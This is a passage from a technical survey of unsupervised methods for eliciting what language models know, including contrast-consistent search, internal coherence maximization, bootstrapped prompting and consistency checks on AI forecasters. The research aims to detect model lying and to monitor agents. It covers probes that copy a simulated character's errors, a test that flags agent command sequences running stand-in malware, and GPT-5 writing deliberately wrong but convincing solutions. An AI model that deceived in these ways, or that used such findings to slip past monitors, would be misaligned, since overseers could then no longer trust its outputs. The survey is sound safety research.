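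CCS sometimes stayed accurate when the model's own answers got worse. When the researchers put a list of wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations held information missing from the output. It is limited evidence about lying, because the unusual prompt may simply have confused the models. A list of *correctly* answered questions affected them in much the same way. CCS also lost accuracy, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when it read the part of UnifiedQA closer to the output.

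A simpler method that used no consistency loss did almost as well, scoring 70.1%. Burns and colleagues subtracted one normalised activation in each pair from the other, found the direction along which these differences varied most (their first principal component), and split the questions by which side of zero their differences fell on along that direction.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, give an algebraic reason for the similarity. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so the variance of their difference is

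E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. A direction along which the pairs differ widely therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

### Any labelling will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from other rules. Suppose a rule h assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the consistency term is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has zero loss even though its verdicts are given by h.

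Real probes rarely output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for probabilities in between. For any probe and any desired set of verdicts, another probe gives those verdicts with the same loss. Wherever the first probe disagrees with the desired verdict, the second outputs 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in place of p⁺ and p⁻. This changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 but not its square. The theorem requires a small correction to the confidence term, because the original rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. That makes the loss asymmetric around 0.5, so a probe that always outputs the same probability would do best at 0.4. The corrected term squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which the replacement leaves unchanged. A perfectly accurate probe therefore has a counterpart with the same loss whose verdicts follow a series of coin tosses.

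These theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might be unable to express them and that training might not find them. Burns and colleagues' hypothesis was about what language models represent, and a proof about the loss can't confirm or refute it. The proof does show that if CCS finds truth, the explanation must lie in the model, the prompts or the training procedure, because the loss doesn't favor truth over other features.

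### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues next tested whether adding an unrelated feature to the prompts would change what CCS found. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt, and trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights. The probes' accuracy at telling whether reviews were positive fell to chance, and many of them instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

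This is surprising because both members of a pair contain the same word, so its effect should cancel when the probe compares them. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models also represent combinations of features. If the activation gap between "positive" and "negative" is slightly different after "Banana" than after "Shed", subtracting the average gap over all prompts leaves a remainder that depends on the word.

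In a more realistic test, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on reviews and included a randomly chosen opinion from her. The probes mostly predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have been tracking her beliefs, since a feature that only detects whether two labels ("positive" or "negative") match would produce the same results. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the probes predicted Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it.

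In another experiment, which resembles the human simulator, Alice identified the topics of short texts correctly unless the topic was a company. She always answered those wrong because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla copied her errors about companies while remaining accurate on other topics, so testing them only on other topics would have missed the problem. The result seems to depend heavily on the model. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL remained accurate on both kinds of topic, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on this dataset with three other models.

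In most of these experiments a probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations did contain information about the right answer, but it was less prominent than some property other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal-component method agreed with each other more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. This supports Scott Emmons's suggestion that CCS works more because of the contrast pairs than because of the consistency loss.

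### Narrowing the choice

Burns has argued that a model will represent only a few truth-like features, so one could list them all and pick the right one. With eight candidates, three well-chosen yes-or-no labels could in principle be enough. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few. Predicting internet text rewards a model for representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Even with a short list, separating truth from "what people believe" requires labels for questions on which people are wrong, and these are the hardest labels to obtain.

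Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractors with a method called cluster normalisation. They first average the two activations in each contrast pair. Since one text in the pair is true and the other is false, the average should carry little information about which text is true, but it still reflects anything the two texts share, such as the word "Banana". They then group pairs with similar averages into clusters and normalise the activations within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset. The table shows each method's accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B, a small open model.

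| Distractor | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Principal component | Principal component with cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

CCS improves substantially in both tests, but only a few of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B had tracked Alice's opinion to begin with. Probes on other models did so more often, but still less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The method also made almost no difference when Laurito and colleagues varied the instructions, for example by presenting the answers as those of a careful professor. They conclude that the method cannot separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

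Later results for cluster normalisation have been less encouraging. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested it on school mathematics problems, with each prompt including a professor's opinion that agreed with one of two solutions at random. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component method. One possible reason is that Alice's opinions divide the reviews into two neat groups, whereas the professor gives a different number for each problem, so the prompts may not form useful clusters. In the paper's wider stress tests, CCS again tended to pick up prominent features.

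The remaining hope is to add constraints. Farquhar and colleagues expect that richer rules would exclude trivial features like "Banana", because a random word doesn't follow logical rules when one combines claims. They are more pessimistic about excluding the beliefs of simulated people, which can obey the same rules as knowledge. Strict rules might exclude a faithful copy of human opinion, since real people contradict themselves, but a consistent version with the same basic mistakes would pass. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) therefore supplements its logical consistency check by requiring that the model be able to predict each answer from the others.

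## Internal coherence maximization: labels that predict one another

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. A pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant, labels a large set of claims as true or false without seeing any correct labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on its own labels. Collin Burns, a co-author, also led the work on contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any way of sorting the claims can pass the consistency test used in contrast-consistent search, so ICM relies mainly on mutual predictability, which means that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others.

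### The objective and the search

Let D be a set of claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ. Its score is

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the rest of D) − I(D).

P is the model's probability for a label when the prompt contains the other claims and their labels as worked examples. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises and low when they look arbitrary. I(D) counts contradictions, and α, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

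Mutual predictability can be high even when the labels are useless. If every label is "True", for example, each one is easy to predict from the rest. The consistency rules are meant to exclude this. Under these rules, two solutions to a maths problem that reach different answers cannot both be correct, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the objective with two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second is about whether hacking unit tests or writing correct code is more harmless. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, there are four possible labellings. Two of them follow no single idea of harm, because one labels honesty and hacking the tests as more harmless, and the other labels lying and writing correct code as more harmless. The model's existing understanding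 of "harmless" favours, of the remaining two, the one that labels honesty and writing correct code as more harmless.

With 2,560 claims there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, too many to check, so the algorithm searches for a good one. It begins by labelling eight claims at random. At each step it picks a claim, usually one that a consistency rule links to a claim it has already labelled, and gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels. If this creates a contradiction, the algorithm tries the consistent combinations of labels for the two claims and chooses the one with the highest score. It always keeps a change that raises U, and it keeps a change that lowers U by d with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls during the search. Early on, this lets it recover from a bad start, and it can revisit old labels at any time.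 In a test with 128 claims per task, it needed two to four steps per claim.

The repair step matters more than the penalty in the formula. With natural logarithms and α = 50, raising the probability of one label from 0.8 to 0.99 adds 10.7 points to U. A contradictory pair lowers U by only 2 points, even though the sum counts it in both orders. U would therefore still rise if that one increase in probability introduced five contradictions. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U without the repair step left many contradictions.

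### Comparisons with human and correct labels

The main experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model judged whether a proposed solution was correct. In TruthfulQA it judged answers to questions that many people get wrong, and in Alpaca it chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The first column of the table gives the test accuracy of a CCS probe, and the other columns give the model's test accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

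| Task | CCS probe | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |

Models trained on ICM's labels scored within about a point of models trained on correct labels on the first two tasks, and beat models trained on human labels on the third, Alpaca. The human labels for Alpaca were a weak baseline because each came from a single annotator, while the test standard was the majority view of four. That standard is also human opinion, so the Alpaca result shows that training on ICM's labels predicted a panel's preferences better than training on individual annotators' labels did.

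In another task, the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people hired for the task were right 60% of the time on the test posts, while the Llama model reached 79.7% with ICM labels and 80.5% with correct ones. Wen and colleagues present this as a case where ICM elicits an ability that exceeds that of humans. But in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that the same model scored about 75% with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original experiments. With correct labels it scored about 78%, slightly less than in the original, so ICM had little room to improve on the score without examples. They suspect that the two no-example scores differ because of the prompt format. The prompt in the original code ended with a stray space, which makes Llama models predict a number next.

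Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM could not solve. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because even a successful search can find only patterns that the model already associates with the task, and mentioning the sun is not part of any ordinary idea of a good poem.

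The largest experiment applied ICM to Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model. Because thousands of long conversations would not fit in a prompt, Wen and colleagues used a variant that divides the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, relabels that part, and repeats. They labelled 5,000 comparisons between replies this way and trained a reward model on them. On RewardBench, it was 6% more accurate than a reward model trained on 512 high-quality human labels, but less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000. The advantage of 5,000 human labels was clearest on two hard test sets, one of them mathematical, where that reward model reached 66% and most of the others were close to chance.

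They then trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, one against the ICM reward model and one against the human-supervised one. A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored both. Their average scores were similar, but the ICM assistant was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. This is encouraging, because the ICM assistant had 250,000 training episodes in which to find flaws in its reward model. But the scoring model was also learned, so the comparison would miss any error it shared with the ICM reward model.

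### Which parts of the method do the work

Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM's labels could match the results of correct labels simply because the model tolerates wrong ones. They randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's, and the model did worse with this set than with ICM's labels. They suggest that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are systematic, and a consistency check is most likely to miss mistakes of that kind.

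Starting the search with eight wrong labels instead of eight random ones lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. Removing the consistency rules made results moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always led the search to give every example the same label. Overall, Wen and colleagues found that removing the rules often left the best achievable accuracy unchanged but made this collapse more likely. They conclude that mutual predictability is the most important term and that the rules mainly prevent the search from satisfying it trivially.

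Shrivastava and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, who also co-wrote the original paper, disagree. They rebuilt the method from simpler pieces. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of correct labels. Such examples show the model the format and the kind of question, but not which answers are right.

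Shrivastava and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap with a procedure they call bootstrapping. The model first labels some claims without examples. A sample of these labels, half "True" and half "False", then goes into the prompt as examples for labelling more claims, and the cycle repeats. They closed 83% to 100% of the gap when they also made the labels consistent after each round, by keeping the answer the model was most confident in and changing any that contradicted it. They name bootstrapping and the consistency rules as the most useful parts of ICM. Their procedure never calculates mutual predictability, though using earlier labels as examples probably raises it.

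On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on the model's direct answers after making them consistent worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. This is better evidence for consistency than the original ablation. The model was often more confident in one solution than in the others, and the consistency rule used that difference to correct its verdicts on the others. This helped because the most confident answer was usually right.

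The results for TruthfulQA are harder to interpret because its consistency rule contains information about the correct labels. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if their correct labels match. For example, four of the answers to a question about Europe's largest non-capital city are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the model must label all four true or all four false. If it is confident that one is false, the rule leads it to label the other three correctly too. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule for comparison but warn that it may inflate accuracy.

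They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and settings that the original team confirmed, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell sharply to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 claims. On the blog posts it reached about 65%, then gradually fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at its peak would have required correct labels, which nobody has in the situations the method is meant for. ICM also took hours to label 256 claims on four high-end processors, because each new label requires recalculating how predictable the others are. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

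ICM also seems to match training on correct labels only when the training set is small. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. They did not test ICM itself at the larger size. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on a few thousand labels mostly learns which of its existing abilities to use, whereas it can learn something new from tens of thousands of correct labels but not from labels it generated itself.

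### Supervision from pretraining

If ICM uses no labels, its accuracy must come from somewhere else. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that it comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a pretrained model:

χ = Σₙ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

The model answers the questions one after another, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. The order should not affect the total, although this is only approximately true for real models. By a standard result in information theory, −χ is the description length of the answers, the number of bits in the shortest code for them.

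The ten unrelated claims discussed earlier show what pretraining adds. Logic gives no reason to prefer any of the 1,024 ways of marking them, so each has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and takes 10 bits to encode. A model pretrained on many texts about the subject might give the correct marking a probability of 1 in 8, which reduces this to 3 bits. The extra information comes from human-written text, and maximizing coherence applies it to the new questions. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the whole process semi-supervised, even though the last stage uses no labels.

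Even when a model's probabilities are right, the most coherent set of answers is not always the most accurate. In one of their examples, a model assigns a 30% probability to a person having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of the four combinations of mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries. The most coherent answer is mayonnaise on both, although mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), as is ketchup on fries (35% to 30%). Mayonnaise on both has the best chance of being entirely correct, but it gets 0.6 answers right on average, while mustard and ketchup get 0.7.

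ICM's objective conditions each label on all the others, whereas χ conditions each label only on the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues expect the two to agree closely when there are many questions and a few more answers barely change the model's predictions. They can disagree when there are few questions. Suppose a model is sure that two claims are equivalent and gives 90% to both being true and 10% to both being false. The joint probability favours labelling both true. But whether both are labelled true or both false, each label is certain given the other, so mutual predictability is the same and doesn't reflect the model's evidence about the claims themselves.

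### What the theory guarantees

The main results concern a learner that has some labelled examples and chooses answers that fit them while keeping the description length short. Let L be the number of bits the model needs to describe the *correct* answers to all the questions, and N the number of labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen answers is at least

1 − √((4L + 2.9 + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N).

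If L is 100 bits and there are 10,000 labelled examples, the learner has a 95% chance of being at least 80% accurate. With 400 examples the formula guarantees nothing. A better pretrained model helps because it assigns the truth a higher probability, which makes L smaller.

A second theorem compares ways of measuring description length. Its lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model used for measuring most closely matches the process that generated the data, and Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest match available. But the theorem requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the description length. For answers that take 100 bits, δ would have to be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so the result concerns outcomes too unlikely ever to be observed. Qiu and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They also note that the method with the best lower bound may not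 be the best in practice, and they did not compare theirs with alternatives.

Neither theorem covers ICM as people use it, because both assume labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable number of unlabelled questions, maximising coherence alone has the same effect as learning from labels, because the pretrained model has already learned from its training data. Their argument relies on two unproved approximations, one about how training loss relates to accuracy and one about averages converging as the number of questions grows.

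They also state that the correct answers must have a shorter description than the average set of answers drawn from the model. Otherwise, the guarantee is vacuous and the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. This can happen even when the condition holds, because the search looks for the *most* coherent answers, and a particular false set can be more coherent than the correct one.

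Their experiments are small. A version of the method that repeatedly resamples answers raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 24.9% to 35.6% on GSM8K questions, and from roughly 30% to 40% on questions not included in the resampling. The sampling was unstable until they mixed in answers from the original prompt. In another experiment, which they describe as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds. Its answers became more alike in tone. When asked about photosynthesis, it eventually wrote "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

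A more promising test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to judge GPT-5's solutions to advanced mathematics problems. The small model gave higher probabilities to deliberately wrong but convincing solutions than to honest ones. When Qiu and colleagues measured how much solutions to related problems raised one another's probability, the honest ones scored higher. They argue that a liar who had to be plausible across many related contexts would in effect have to tell the truth. That claim is too general, because a well-developed false theory can also be plausible across many contexts. GPT-5 also wrote the wrong solutions in response to a simple instruction to deceive, with no chance to adapt them to the new measure.

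### When another pattern fits better

The argument for ICM assumes that truth is the pattern that best organises the model's answers. This may not hold for the pairs of maths solutions on which cluster normalisation failed, where the professor in the prompt is right half the time. Suppose the model can predict the correct label from the others with probability 0.8, because some of the problems are hard, but the professor's choice with probability 0.99, because it only has to read the prompt. With α = 50, following the professor then scores 10.7 points more per label, or about 2,700 points more over 256 labels. The consistency rules do not prevent this, since always picking the professor's solution never labels both solutions in a pair as the better one.

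ICM reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA, even though the questions involve popular misconceptions and "what most people believe" was available as a rival pattern. This seems to be evidence against the argument, but the leak in the consistency rule makes the result hard to rely on. Canavan and colleagues tested the argument more directly with datasets in which rival patterns competed more strongly with the truth. Roger and several people who worked on the bootstrapping study also took part.

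They used bootstrapped few-shot prompting instead of ICM. It is a related method that takes less compute, and Shrivastava and colleagues had found that it gives labels of similar accuracy. They describe their version as having no consistency rules and no explicit predictability score, so their results are only indirect evidence about ICM. They compared it with direct questioning, prompts with random labels, and several kinds of probe, including contrast-consistent search and the principal-component method. Another probe learned from labelled examples of an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. They used prompts and probes with correct labels as an upper limit. None of the models could write out its reasoning before answering.

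#### Salient features other than truth

The first tests used Llama 3.1 8B. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the GSM8K prompts included the professor's random opinion. When Canavan and colleagues instead added extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks, to a random solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. When they changed a random solution's tense, most stayed within 2 points. The likely reason is that the model represents agreement with an authority much more prominently than it represents tense. The features' relation to the truth cannot explain the differences, since none of the three helped identify the right answer.

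They also tested the methods on LIAR, a collection of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts, where the competing feature, political leaning, was already present. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the labels from every method except ensembles of principal components matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. All the methods correctly gave mainly political labels when the prompt asked about political leaning.

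In Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the two competing features were toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked about explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping's labels therefore matched the requested feature on one dataset but not on the other. Prompt wording evidently has some influence on which feature the labels match, but not enough to rely on.

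#### Training sets with few examples of one kind

People who want to detect rare misbehaviour will mostly have examples of good behaviour. This imbalance should be a serious problem for probes that normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately. If every claim in the training set is false, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference the probe needs. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in GSM8K from 0% to 100%. When all the solutions were correct, contrast-consistent search and the principal-component method did much worse than on a balanced set, as expected. When all were incorrect, both methods did as well as on the balanced set or better, which nobody has explained.

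A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. Some came from an AI agent doing its assigned task, and others from an agent that also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Its training data included no command sequences, so the imbalance could not affect it.

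*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that performance was poor even with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences, because of distracting features such as length. This was despite an accidental clue in the data. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so detecting its style would have helped.

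Bootstrapping also has a problem with rare cases, because the recipe of Shrivastava and colleagues gives each label half of the examples in every prompt. If 1% of a pool of 512 sequences are malicious, the pool contains about 5 malicious sequences. A prompt with 32 examples would need 16 labeled malicious, so at least 11 of those labels would be wrong.

#### Questions without a correct answer

The third dataset mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political opinions, for example on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good judge would be confident about the mathematics and score the opinions near the middle. Canavan and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama and measured how much of the spread in the combined scores came from the mathematical ones. The share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of question alike and approaches 100% if it gives all the opinions the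 same middle score.

Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC above 0.8. But the share was below 60% for every method that lacked correct labels for the task, so these methods were roughly as confident about politics as about arithmetic. Contrast-consistent search mostly separated the mathematics from the politics. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct.

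This is to be expected from an objective that rewards predictability. Labels on political claims are easier to predict from one another when they follow a party line than when they reflect honest uncertainty. ICM has the same weakness in principle, since it can only answer "True" or "False". Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that combining mathematics and politics is artificial. The contrast between the two subjects probably made some methods look worse than they would on more uniform material.

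### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues combined many probes in the hope that at least one tracked the truth. They added 128 or 256 random probes or principal components one at a time, reversing any probe that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. This method also searches for agreement, so if most of the probes respond to political leaning, the combined vote will too.

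The other remedy was to add labelled examples of an easy task. One version trained a single probe jointly on number comparisons and on the contrast-consistent search loss for the difficult task. Another weighted the members of an ensemble by how well they compared numbers, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task counted about 55 times as much as one at chance. The labels add a little ground truth and should reduce the influence of a probe that only detects political leaning, since political leaning is unrelated to which number is larger. But a probe could be good at comparing numbers without tracking truth on other tasks.

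Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges. The ensembles of principal components were robust to the political feature in LIAR but not to toxicity in Civil Comments. Canavan and colleagues could tell which ensemble had failed because they had correct labels for both datasets. A developer without such labels would have two internally consistent ensembles, built in the same way, and could not tell that one of them was predicting something other than the intended property.

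## AI forecasters: consistency as a test and as a correction

The outcomes of most forecasts eventually become known, so researchers can measure forecasters' consistency immediately and later check whether the more consistent ones were also more accurate.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed consistency tests for models whose answers people can't verify. Leela, a chess engine that plays far above human level, sometimes gave different chances of winning to a position and its mirror image. GPT-4's forecasts for quantities that can only move in one direction, such as sporting records, often went both up and down from year to year. Experiments are needed to show how strongly passing these checks indicates that a model is reliable.

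### Measuring contradiction as a profit

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment with ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Some are the familiar negation, paraphrase and conditional rules. Others link more questions. For example, the probability that the space industry's revenue passes $1 trillion should equal the average of two conditional probabilities, one if the Democrats win the House of Representatives and one if they don't, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

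To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues measured each by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. With fixed prices, this profit would be unlimited because the trader could repeat the same bets forever, so the researchers assumed a logarithmic market maker, whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from a to b earns ln b − ln a dollars if the claim is true, and ln(1 − b) − ln(1 − a) if it is false.

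Suppose a forecaster gives q(P) to a claim and q(not-P) to its denial. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p. The profit is

2 ln p − ln q(P) − ln(1 − q(not-P)) if P is true, and
2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q(P)) − ln q(not-P) if P is false.

The guaranteed profit is largest when p makes the two equal, and it is then

−2 ln( √[q(P)(1 − q(not-P))] + √[(1 − q(P)) q(not-P)] ).

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns about 0.01 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but the trader earns nearly 0.06 from them because the logarithmic market maker penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

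These payments are differences in logarithmic score, so the profit is also the improvement that the dominance theorem guarantees. Paleka and colleagues also used a second measure, the frequentist metric, which measures how surprising a contradiction would be if the forecaster had estimated each probability separately from a limited number of simulated futures.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

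Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All had known answers by late August 2024. GPT-4o combined the questions into related groups, and a further model call rejected groups that didn't have the intended logical structure. The study tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Most were tested both answering directly and answering after writing out their reasoning, which made 15 forecasters in total. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, violated the negation rule on more than half of the question pairs.

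The table shows the correlation between the trader's profit and the Brier score across forecasters. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | q(P) + q(not-P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get equal probabilities | 0.57 | 0.13 |
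| Consequence | If P implies Q, q(P) ≤ q(Q) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | q(P) + q(Q) = q(P or Q) + q(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | q(P and Q) lies within the limits set by q(P) and q(Q) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | q(P or Q) lies within the limits set by q(P) and q(Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | q(P or Q) = q(P) + q(Q and not-P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | q(P) × q(Q given P) = q(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
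| Double conditional | The same rule for three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | q(P) is the weighted average of q(P given Q) and q(P given not-Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Much of the spread in the table may come from whether a forecaster can pass a check by answering 0.5 to everything. Such a forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. It fails only "but", conditional and double conditional, and these three have the highest correlations on the news questions. Forecasters that stay close to 0.5 can pass the other seven without knowing anything, which makes those checks poor guides to accuracy. The pattern is weaker on questions from the forecasting sites, where the two conditional checks still have the highest correlations and the correlation for "but" is only 0.20.

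Chance also affects these correlations. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, so at most 14 remained. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.75 to 0.21, which includes zero. The real uncertainty is larger, because several forecasters were the same model prompted in two ways. The 0.92 figure is the highest of many correlations, so it probably overstates the relationship.

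A larger problem is that better models tend to be better at everything. If general ability makes a model both consistent and accurate, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the checks with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that involves no forecasting. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the first set of questions and 0.38 on the second. The ten checks together correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49. The conditional check had a much stronger correlation, so it may measure something more specific to forecasting.

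Consistency can be used to rank forecasters on questions whose answers are years away, provided that its correlation with accuracy also holds for distant events. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 groups of questions about events up to 2028 for this purpose. The ranking can work even if general ability explains the correlation, but in that case making a given forecaster more consistent need not make it more accurate.

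### The correlation in newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found an even stronger relationship among 15 models, most of them much newer, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, and the models answered a separate prompt about each one. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked, this time with fixed prices and a cap on the total stake.

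The profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. General ability probably doesn't fully explain the consistency ranking, since GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was more consistent than every newer model in the test.

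Part of the correlation is arithmetic. A profit of 0.199 means that at least one of the 14 probabilities must change by 0.199 or more to make the set coherent. By the dominance theorem, the total Brier loss is then at least 0.199² ≈ 0.04 higher than it needed to be. That is about 0.003 per question, or roughly a seventh of the range of scores across the models. Daily stock returns are also very hard to predict, so knowledge does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones, and careless errors explain more of the difference in their scores. The correlation could well be weaker on political or scientific questions, where knowledge matters more. Several of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

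The same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on the prompt. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, its contradictions almost disappeared. Contradictions increased several-fold when the person asking mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Even a relevant news headline made the forecasts less consistent. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical over five runs. Comparisons between models therefore need identical prompts, and a different prompt might change the ranking.

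### Correcting forecasts by arbitrage

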